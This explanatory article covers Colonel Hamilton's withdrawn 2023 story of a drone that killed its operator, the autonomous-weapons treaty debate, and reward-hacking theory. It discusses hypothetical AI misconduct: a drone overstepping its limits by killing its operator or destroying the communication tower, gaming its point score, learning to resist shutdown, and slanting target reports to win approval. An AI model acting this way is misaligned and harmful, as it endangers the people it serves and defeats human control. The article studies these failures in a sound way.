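# The Tucker Hamilton drone story and the debate over military AI and autonomous weapons

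## What Hamilton said and what he withdrew

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a defence conference in London that in a simulation a drone had killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from scoring points. When the story spread on social media about a week later, Hamilton withdrew most of it, saying that the Air Force had never run such a simulation and that he had been describing a thought experiment.

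The story kept circulating after the correction, partly because it bore on an existing debate about how far people may leave the decision to use force to a machine. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The United States does not support a ban and relies on its own policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which the department had revised four months before Hamilton spoke. How much evidence the story of a drone killing its supervisor provides in that debate depends on exactly what Hamilton claimed and what he withdrew.

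### The talk

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation, held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023, with just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, reported on it in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a very long article mostly about Ukraine, new fighter programmes and procurement. The article covers Hamilton near the end, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, is already here.

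In their account, Hamilton warned the audience against relying too much on AI. He said it is easy to trick and finds strategies that nobody expected. He illustrated the second point with the drone, whose mission was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites.

In the first, the drone earns points by destroying SAM sites. It identifies a site, and a human operator tells it whether to attack. Sometimes the operator says no even though the threat is real. The drone then misses out on points, so it kills the operator.

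In the second, the trainers try to fix this by taking points away if the drone kills the operator. The drone stops killing the operator and instead destroys the communication tower that the operator uses to send the order not to attack.

Hamilton described all this as something his own side had done. "We were training it in simulation," he said of the first stage, and of the second, "We trained the system". In the words Robinson and Bridgewater quote, he never indicates that the case was imaginary. They introduced it as "one simulated test".

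Some of the most repeated language came from Robinson and Bridgewater rather than Hamilton. They wrote, in their own paraphrase, that the AI "decided" that the human's refusals were interfering with its "higher mission". Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) then printed that sentence as a direct quotation from Hamilton. This matters because a "higher mission" suggests a machine with convictions, whereas Hamilton's quoted explanation was that the system "got its points by killing that threat". He also described the system in human terms, saying that it "started realising" what the operator was doing, but he tied its behaviour to a score.

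### The spread and the correction

News reports of the talk appeared on Thursday 1 June, after extracts from the society's article had begun to circulate on Twitter. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators …* (2023) reproduces one of the tweets, which users shared hundreds of times. The tweet summarises the story in a few short sentences without the word "simulation", so readers had to look at the attached screenshot to learn that nobody had died. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, from a news site with a military readership, mentioned the simulation but presented it as a real Air Force exercise. By 2 June the story had also reached Instagram, in a video whose speaker said that the drone "had a mind of its own". Tuquero (2023) later rated the video false in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation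 in which military drone killed …*.

Defense News asked to speak to Hamilton on the Thursday, but he was unavailable, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. He instead went to the society, which added a note to its article on 2 June. In it, Hamilton "admits he 'mis-spoke'" and says the rogue drone was a thought experiment "from outside the military". According to the note, the Air Force has not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated.

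Hamilton withdrew the claim that a simulation had taken place, but he maintained that the outcome he had described was plausible. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society, "nor would we need to" in order to see this. He added that the example, though hypothetical, illustrated real challenges with AI-powered systems. The note even describes the thought experiment as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes", and "likely" is a much stronger claim than "plausible".

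Before 2 June Hamilton appeared to be reporting a simulation result, and afterwards he was giving an opinion about what the result would be. That opinion may be sound, since an experienced tester can know that a design will fail without building it. But a reported simulation would have been evidence that a particular training set-up produces this behaviour. A thought experiment can't provide that evidence because its author chooses the ending, so anyone who cites the drone story after 2 June can rely only on the reasoning behind it.

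The Air Force gave its own explanation on the same day, and it does not quite match Hamilton's. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". In the version that she gave Full Fact she also called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", and added that the colonel's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". These descriptions are not interchangeable:

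- A thought experiment is an invented case, which someone sets up in order to reason about it.
- An anecdote is ordinarily a short account of something that happened, so "anecdotal" is an odd word for an event that did not happen. Stefanek may have meant only that Hamilton told the story as an illustration.
- Words "taken out of context" are words that meant something else in their original setting. For that to be true here, Hamilton would have to have told his audience that the case was imaginary, and the society's editors would have to have left it out.

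Hamilton said he misspoke and did not claim that anyone had left anything out. The Air Force moved further towards blaming the press. When DefenseScoop asked to interview him, a spokesperson replied that the service had clarified his remarks "immediately after inaccurate reporting occurred" (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled …*, 2023). Hamilton's correction does not dispute the society's quotations. If they are correct, the early reports accurately repeated his own misstatement.

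The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was …* raised the possibility that an obscure, purely virtual test had taken place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton worked, without a press office at headquarters knowing about it. Full Fact acknowledged that it could not verify what the Air Force or its partners had run. But Hamilton, who commanded a test organisation at Eglin, also denied that the test took place. He was the only person to have said that it did, so no evidence for it remained once he withdrew the claim. He denied only that the Air Force had tested weaponised AI "in this way", which leaves open whether it had tested weaponised AI in other ways.

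The origin of the scenario is still unclear. Hamilton said it came from outside the military but did not name a person, a company or a publication, and Full Fact could find no further details. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told DefenseScoop in an email that the thought experiment was an example of the department "taking safety seriously", which made it sound as if the department had devised it. Hamilton may have borrowed the scenario and Air Force staff may then have discussed it, which would make both men right, but neither has said so. It is also unclear whether the "we" in Hamilton's telling was in the original or was his own addition.

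### Hamilton's position

The story spread widely partly because of who told it. Hamilton was a fighter pilot who had become an experimental test pilot on the F-35, and he had directed the AI research programme the Air Force runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In May 2023 he was the service's chief of AI test and operations, and since 2022 he had also commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin, which flies tests of munitions and aircraft. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that Hamilton was one of the few insiders who "really gets it".

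Earlier in his career, Hamilton worked on Auto-GCAS, a system that takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved lives, but he told the London audience that pilots resisted it because it took the controls away from them.

By 2023 he was involved in a more ambitious project with the same aircraft. VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model ("Viper" is the pilots' name for the F-16), was a plan to load self-flying software into six F-16s. According to Air Force Times, human pilots would take off and fly to the test area, where the software would take over and carry out the experiment. The Air Force expected to spend about $120 million on the project over five years. Hamilton's listeners therefore had good reason to take him literally when he said "we" and "simulation" in the same sentence.

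Hamilton had warned about AI before. In a 2022 interview with Defence IQ Press, which The War Zone quotes, he called AI "very brittle", meaning easy to trick or manipulate, and asked for more insight into why the software makes its decisions. The drone in the story has a different fault, since nobody tricks it and it fails because it pursues points too effectively.

Hamilton does not seem to have given a full public account of the episode since. He discussed military AI on a podcast from the Air Force's own magazine, dated 30 January 2024, but the written summary of *At Altitude* does not mention the drone (Eddins, 2024). On Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast, he was more reassuring about AI than he had been in London. According to the hosts' summary, he blamed a "Hollywood bias" for making AI seem scarier than it is and described AI as software that "has to follow very narrow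 rules that humans establish". This does not quite retract the drone story, in which the drone follows its rule to collect points and the trouble lies in what the rule omits. Still, someone who had heard only that podcast would not guess that he had called the killing of an operator a plausible outcome.

Hamilton may have come closest to returning to the subject in an interview after he left the Air Force. Davies's *Will AI replace fighter pilots* lists a chapter of nearly eight minutes called "Thought Exercise Presentation" but does not identify the exercise. Hamilton's self-improvement book, *Unlocking the Last 20%*, came out in March 2026. Its publisher advertises his work on autonomous aircraft but does not mention his London talk.

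### The terms of the dispute

Arguments about the drone often turn to whether a human was "in the loop", a phrase people do not always use in the same way. The US definitions are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does rather than by how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service matches these classes to the more familiar "loop" terms.

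| Class of weapon | What it does once someone activates it | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | By design, engages only targets that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and stop it | On the loop |
| Autonomous weapon system with no such supervision | Selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator | Out of the loop |

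The directive classifies operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they need no approval before they attack. Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to the target after launch, provided a person chose the target. That person may choose a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of target, such as any tank of a given model.

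Hamilton's drone is hard to classify under this scheme. The society's account gives the human the "final go/no go", which puts the operator in the loop and makes the drone semi-autonomous. But a drone that cannot fire without approval gains nothing by killing the only person who can give it. Killing the operator helps its score only if it may attack whenever nobody forbids it, and then the operator is only on the loop. Hamilton's words fit either arrangement, because his operator sometimes approves an attack and sometimes forbids one, and Hamilton never says what the drone does when it receives no instruction. The War Zone noticed this problem when it still believed the test was real, and asked whether the software had been free to rewrite its own parameters.

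The same article wrongly states, as many people believe, that US policy keeps a human in the loop for decisions about lethal force. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that this neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires manual control of them. It requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

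Campaigners for a treaty want international law to require meaningful human control, which is a different standard from the directive's appropriate level of human judgment. Diplomats can spend a long time debating the difference. For example, a commander might study an area, conclude that only enemy radars are operating there, and release a weapon that selects its own targets among them. That decision can meet the directive's standard even though no one approved each target, but campaigners would ask whether anyone controlled the strikes.

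## What campaigners and defence analysts made of the story

People still disagreed about the lesson of the drone story after Hamilton's correction, because hardly anyone's argument depended on the simulation being real. Campaigners used the story to argue for a treaty, while most of the defence specialists who commented thought that, if anything, it showed a military being careful.

### The campaign for a treaty

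Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, is the main campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It published its response, *US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone*, after the Air Force's denial. The campaign acknowledged that no simulation had taken place but argued that the scenario "nevertheless shows the urgent need for international law" to ensure meaningful human control over the use of force.

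The campaign argued that machines do not see the world as people do. It said autonomous weapons act on data that reduce people to objects, or "numbers to be processed". Hamilton's story fits this description. The drone loses no points for killing its operator until the trainers add a penalty, and then the operator's life counts only as that number of points. The campaign concluded that states should not allow machines to kill people at all.

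The campaign also listed harms that have actually happened: mistaken arrests in the United States after facial recognition errors, the automation of the benefits system in the Netherlands, and AI-powered surveillance of Palestinians. These cases are better evidence than an invented drone, but they concern a different problem. They involve systems that misjudge people or help officials watch them, while the drone in Hamilton's story identifies the missile sites correctly.

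"Shows" is too strong a word for a made-up case, but lawyers often use hypothetical cases to find gaps in a rule, and the drone can serve that purpose whether or not anyone simulated it. The campaign did not explain how its rule would apply to the drone. It said that more than 90 countries already wanted a legal instrument on autonomy in weapons, about three times the number that the Congressional Research Service counts as supporting a ban. The numbers presumably differ because an instrument could restrict some weapons without prohibiting all of them.

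### Weapons already in use

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, wanted a treaty too, but thought people could argue for one without "dystopian sci-fi narratives". In a June 2023 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, they turned from Hamilton's imaginary drone to loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area, find a target and destroy it by crashing into it. Armed forces had already used them in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. Fewer than ten countries made them in 2017, and nearly 24 did by mid-2022.

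The earliest loitering munitions were designed for much the same task as Hamilton's drone. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for radars and attacks them, and many experts consider it an autonomous weapon. Newer models have a wider range of targets. Of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied, 14 had target profiles that included people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The anti-personnel models can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so whoever launches one may not know exactly what it will hit or where.

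These figures describe what manufacturers designed and advertised. They do not measure how often a machine chose the target, and Bode and Watts said that forces did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. Most manufacturers say that an operator watches through a datalink and must authorise the attack. Bode and Watts questioned how meaningful that authorisation is. Under the stress of combat, an operator may trust what the system suggests, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. An operator may also know too little about the scene to question a suggested target. In either case, the approval becomes a formality. They raised this as a possibility suggested by research on automation bias and did not present observations of crews using these weapons.

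Their other concern was that some of these weapons seem able to attack without approval even if nobody uses them that way. Their main example is the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts appeared to report that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it a year earlier to attack militias without human supervision. STM replied that the operator fully performs the weapon's missions. Before the panel's report, STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Both descriptions can be true, since a weapon can have an autonomous mode that nobody switches on. But outsiders cannot tell from a manufacturer's statements which mode a force used, and Bode and Watts warned that these statements tend to serve commercial interests.

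A similar question arose about Ukraine in June 2026, but this time the drone maker claimed autonomy instead of denying it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian developer, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a short summary of that report, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the drones reportedly cut their communications link once in "Terminator mode".

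The claim still depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, as STM did. The claim may never be confirmed, because drones that work without a datalink may leave no operator logs or video, as Mako pointed out. The Associated Press was still cautious about the wider question in November 2026. Its report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributed to activists the view that drones able to strike independently had been used in "some select instances" but not widely rolled out.

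If Kokhanovskyy is right, a force with access to this capability used it, as Bode and Watts had said could happen. In his account nobody approved the attacks, which goes beyond the problem of careless approval. Bode and Watts's argument loses little if he is wrong, because it never depended on a fully autonomous strike.

More ordinary uses of drones in Ukraine support them better. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, describes drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes small modules, each a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that recognise targets and steer a drone on its final approach. Manufacturers can fit them to many kinds of drone. When a person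 picks the target first, such a drone is semi-autonomous under the US definitions, much like a fire-and-forget missile. But a module that can recognise a target and fly to it already has most of the capabilities needed to choose one, so a software setting may be all that separates a semi-autonomous weapon from an autonomous one.

### Defence officials and analysts

The people DefenseScoop interviewed about the episode were much less alarmed. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who had helped steer the January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, said that the thought experiment "should increase confidence" in the department, because it showed people working through safety problems before they had even reached a simulation. That is a good argument, because people can easily fix a fault they find this early, before it can kill anyone in combat.

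Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, had guessed from the start that Hamilton was describing an exercise of this kind. The military calls a group discussion of what might go wrong a BOGGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Such a discussion makes a weapon safer only if somebody then changes a design or adds a test, and Horowitz did not mention any change resulting from this one.

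When she first heard the story, Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". She was also dismayed that the story was feeding fears out of science fiction. But she took seriously the underlying worry that a system may do things its builders neither expected nor wanted, which AI researchers call the alignment problem. She was glad that officers like Hamilton were thinking about it, and she wanted engineers to explain to the public what they do to prevent it.

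Shanahan thought the Air Force had wasted a chance to do that. He said that some people do not trust the US military with AI, that the story "confirmed their worst fears", and that the retraction made little difference afterwards. He doubted that the events could have happened as Hamilton described them and believed the Pentagon's review process would have caught such a fault. He wanted the Air Force to put Hamilton in front of 20 reporters to explain how it tests AI. The Air Force did not give DefenseScoop an interview with Hamilton.

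Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had previously worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon. He called the story a good thought experiment because AI systems sometimes do surprising things and the military should anticipate them, though he was sceptical that a machine would knowingly turn on its controller. He thought Hamilton had been trying to make a point about AI safety and had put it imprecisely, so he understood why the Pentagon had reacted defensively this time. But he thought its habit of refusing to engage was unhelpful, and he hoped the episode would lead to more discussion between the department, AI safety experts and the public. He noted that military AI had caused controversy before, as when Google ended its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse surveillance footage.

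All four had worked in the armed forces or the Pentagon, and Horowitz, Shanahan and Scharre had each helped to build the policies or institutions whose reputation was at stake. They know the system well, but they also have reasons to view it favourably. Scharre pointed to the Pentagon's published guidelines and strategy on responsible AI. Those documents describe what the department intends to do, but outsiders would need test results, including unfavourable ones, to judge whether it succeeds.

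### Wood's defence of failed tests

The most developed argument on this side comes from Nathan Wood, a researcher at Ghent University who works on the ethics of war. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) argues that if the simulation had really taken place, the test would have served its purpose. Militaries test weapons to find dangerous behaviour before fielding them. A drone that fired on its operator would fail the test, and its developers would then have to fix it, reduce the risk to an acceptable level or cancel the project.

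Wood worried more about the public reaction. He argued that if every disclosed failure brings calls to stop development, developers will hide their mistakes rather than make fewer. He gave the example of six F-22 fighters that lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in February 2007. The pilots got home, and engineers soon fixed the software. Wood imagined that a manufacturer that knew of the fault but feared a scandal could have said nothing and kept the aircraft away from the date line until a war sent them across it.

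The incentive he describes is real, but the F-22 also shows the limits of testing, since the fault appeared when the aircraft were already flying across the Pacific. Stop Killer Robots had asked governments to negotiate a treaty, not the Air Force to scrap a project over a failed test. A treaty could prohibit some weapons, but it could also require the thorough and open testing that Wood wants.

Wood found something to admire in the drone. He borrowed two benchmarks for autonomous weapons from Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College. In the first, a robot that is badly equipped for its task has to discover new ways to fight. In the second, it departs from its orders to serve a greater aim. Wood considered the drone "clearly a failure" but thought it was moving towards both. The drone fits the first benchmark better than the second. A soldier who disobeys an order for good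 reasons understands what his commander wants, whereas the drone disregards this to score points. Still, Wood identified a real difficulty for weapon designers, because they want machines that find unexpected solutions and some of those solutions will be terrible.

He also called the campaign's response "somewhat beside the point". The campaign was demanding human control, but Hamilton's drone was already under it, because an operator could prevent its attacks.

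This is right as a warning about how to word a treaty. If the law required only that a person be able to veto each attack, the drone would comply when it took off. Wood describes the control that the designers intended, but the drone later removes it, by killing the operator in one version of the story and by cutting the communication link in the other.

Bode and Watts's work offers a more general reply, that a person can have formal power of approval and still control very little. Bode and Watts worried about an operator who approves too readily, whereas Hamilton's operator refuses often enough that the drone loses points, so automation bias cannot explain what goes wrong in his story. Both cases still support judging a person's control over a weapon by whether the veto works in the conditions where people will use it. Hamilton's drone fails that test, so Wood's objection works against a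 treaty that asks only for a veto, but not against one that asks for meaningful control.

The campaign still has to say what would be enough, and part of the answer would have to be technical. For instance, a treaty might require a weapon to hold its fire when it loses contact with its operator, and someone would have to test whether it does. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. Wood ended by saying that developers must make weapons "subject to meaningful human control", the campaign's own phrase.

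They disagree more about existing weapons. Wood counted loitering munitions among the autonomous weapons militaries have used for decades and said critics do not commonly object to these "tested platforms". But Bode and Watts had objected to loitering munitions that same month.

### The treaty talks since 2023

Stop Killer Robots had ended its response to the drone story by looking ahead to the UN General Assembly that autumn, where it got part of what it wanted. On 1 November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) records that the resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise. The full Assembly confirmed the resolution with 152 votes in favour, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt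 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

According to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the 2024 resolution led to informal talks in New York the following year, open to non-governmental organisations as well as states. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), took the record vote as a reason to start work on a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the First Committee went further in 2025 and called for the long-running talks in Geneva to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the final vote that year.

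| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full General Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

These large majorities support discussing the problem, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states to give up any weapon. Fewer governments support a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from November 2026.

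The campaign made that count halfway through the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place. The convention has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. Many favoured what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that can operate without human control and regulate the rest. In May 2023, the month of Hamilton's talk, a Russian diplomat told a UN debate that human control was the priority for many delegations, but "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". Hiebert quotes the remark in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

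Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties begin negotiating rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., both "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

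Løvold blames Russia and the United States. He writes for a publication of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. In his account, the United States had helped to weaken the text over several months, but Russia was reportedly the country that refused the word "negotiate" on the last night. ABC News also attributes the accusation against both countries to activists. According to the United Nations, only five countries, including Russia and the United States, voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution that set up informal exchanges on military AI.

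The agreement of 21 November 2026 provides for two more years of talks, with no commitment to a treaty. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the talks may produce either binding or optional rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026.

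Horowitz, by now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had warned in February that the UN negotiations might become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". China, Israel, Russia and the United States had just refused to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, and he worried that governments would write rules that the main military powers ignore. Bode and Watts had made a similar complaint in 2023, when they said that diplomats paid too little attention to weapons already in service. They worried that the main military powers would set the rules through practice while negotiations continued. Løvold advises governments that want binding law to pursue it outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not veto it, though neither country would have to join.

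## Could a drone trained on points turn on its operator?

Hamilton maintained that a drone could plausibly kill its operator, while Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that "it couldn't have happened", at least in the way Hamilton described. Paul Scharre also doubted that a machine would knowingly turn on its controller. He said trained systems more often take their directions literally or find "hacks in their reward system".

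Scharre's explanation fits Hamilton's story better than his own scepticism suggests. A drone that kills its operator to collect more points is exploiting its reward system, which it can do without understanding what an operator is. It is harder to say what kind of training would produce such a drone.

### How a veto becomes an obstacle

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Over many runs, the training procedure makes actions that led to a high total reward more likely. Nobody has to show the agent how to earn the reward, so it may find good tactics its designers had not thought of, or tactics they would have forbidden. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

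Hamilton gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there are ten SAM sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator vetoes attacks on four of them. The drone may fire unless it receives a veto, and it earns points for every site it destroys, vetoed or not.

| What the drone does | No penalty | 20-point penalty for killing the operator | 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
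| Obeys every veto | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The drone loses 40 points to the four vetoes, so a penalty for killing the operator works only if it is larger than 40. A 50-point penalty would be enough with this operator, but not with a more cautious one who vetoed six sites. Obeying would then earn 40 points, and killing the operator would earn 50 even after the penalty. If the trainers raised the penalty to a million points, the drone would still do best by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. They could penalise that too, but they would have to think of everything else the veto depends on.

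The drone could learn to attack its operator without "realising" any of this, to use Hamilton's word. It might hit the operator's position by chance in an early run. The strike would earn no points, but with no vetoes afterwards the run would end with an unusually high total, so training would make the actions in that run slightly more likely.

One fix is to award points only for strikes the operator has approved. A drone that starts by killing the operator or destroying the tower then earns nothing, while an obedient one still earns 60. But the drone would earn 100 if the operator approved every strike, so it still gains from each extra approval. If the operator relies on the drone's own reports about a target, training could favour reports that win approval over accurate ones. The operator would survive but have less real control, much as Bode and Watts feared for other reasons. The fix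 also changes only what the drone learns, and nothing physically prevents it from firing without approval in a situation its training did not cover.

The other fix is a lock on the weapon that opens only when it receives a new approval signal for each strike. If the drone's software cannot alter the lock, the drone could not fire after destroying the communication tower, whatever it had learned. But an enemy could also disarm the drone by jamming the signal, which gives armed forces a reason to want weapons that work without a link. Directive 3000.09 has a rule on lost communications. On a loitering munition, the lock would have to control where the aircraft may fly, because the aircraft is itself the weapon. The lock also cannot confirm that the person who approved a strike had good reason to.

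### What the simulation would have needed

For the behaviour to appear, a simulation that scored vetoed strikes would also have needed four features:

- The operator and the tower exist in it as things that can be destroyed. If the operator is only a stream of yes and no messages, there is nobody to attack.
- The drone is free to attack them.
- The drone makes enough trial runs to stumble on the tactic. If it picks targets at random from ten SAM sites, an operator and a tower, one attack in six will hit the operator or the tower. In a simulated landscape with thousands of objects, it might never happen.
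- The drone may fire when no veto arrives, since otherwise it gains nothing by removing the operator.

The War Zone asked why the drone only lost points for attacking its own side when the designers could have ruled such attacks out, for example by geofencing, which sets boundaries that the software may not cross. This would prevent the drone from attacking its operator, so no penalty would be needed.

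It also asked about fail-safes, such as a kill switch on a separate channel, a self-destruct device, or a way to shut off the weapons, engine or sensors. In the field, any of these might have stopped the drone in time. In training, their effect is less certain. A run that ends early earns few points, so the drone might learn to avoid whatever gets it shut down, or to prevent the shutdown.

Shanahan's scepticism is reasonable if he meant that a competent team would not build a simulation like this, but "couldn't have happened" is too strong as a claim about reinforcement learning. The designers would have to model the operator as a possible target, leave that target unprotected and treat silence as permission to fire. These are ordinary design decisions that need no new technology, and someone could make them carelessly.

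### Tetris and the red button

Scharre's favourite example of a reward hack was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. He called it a reinforcement learning bot. The example appears to come from *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), which was written for a humorous computer science conference but describes a program that really worked.

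Murphy's program, which did not use reinforcement learning, analyzed a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo game to find numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score or the level. It then searched for button presses that would raise those numbers by trying out possible futures in a simulated console. It played Tetris terribly, stacking the pieces worse than chance and completing no lines, perhaps because the game gives a few points for each piece placed. When the next piece was about to end the game, the program paused and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising future, then resumed and killed three monsters.

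The Tetris example supports Scharre's main point, because the program exploited its goal without understanding the game. It could do this only because pausing was a permitted move, just as Hamilton's drone could attack its operator only if its permitted actions included that attack. But a program that simulates the results of its moves before acting can find such a trick far more easily than one that must find it by chance, so the example provides little evidence about how soon a drone would find a similar trick.

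*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses Hamilton's problem more directly. It examines when an agent would learn to stop a person from interrupting it, for example by disabling the "big red button" that shuts it down.

They imagined a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner protects the robot by shutting it down and carrying it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Working outside is now worth about 0.5 on average, so the owner has accidentally taught the robot to stay indoors.

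Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Orseau and Armstrong compared two common ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both estimate how much future reward each action will bring. After each step, they revise the estimate towards a new figure:

- Q-learning uses the reward just received + γ × the value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses the reward just received + γ × the value of the next action actually taken.

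Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a person forces the agent to stop, Sarsa's update counts the stop as a normal consequence of being in that situation, which lowers the estimate. Q-learning's update is calculated as if the best action will follow, so the interruption has no lasting effect on its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible", meaning that the agent eventually behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again. Sarsa needs a small change to meet this definition, which is to base its update on the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

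If Hamilton's trainers had used Q-learning and built the veto as an override of this kind, the vetoes would not have lowered the drone's estimates, and it would have gained nothing by killing the operator. But the proof assumes the designers have already chosen the right reward. Hamilton's drone earns points for forbidden strikes, so it would leave the operator alone but still fire at vetoed sites whenever the override failed. The proof also requires the override to fail occasionally during training so that the agent keeps exploring, which is tolerable only in a simulation. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether the result could easily be extended to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly.

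### Language models that act against people

More recent evidence comes from experiments on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which companies also use as agents that read email and operate software. The researchers don't train the model on points for the task. They give it a role, a goal and a situation, mostly in words, and watch what it does. Scharre's doubt about "higher-level understanding" applies less to these models, because a model that reads an office's email can work out who is about to shut it down.

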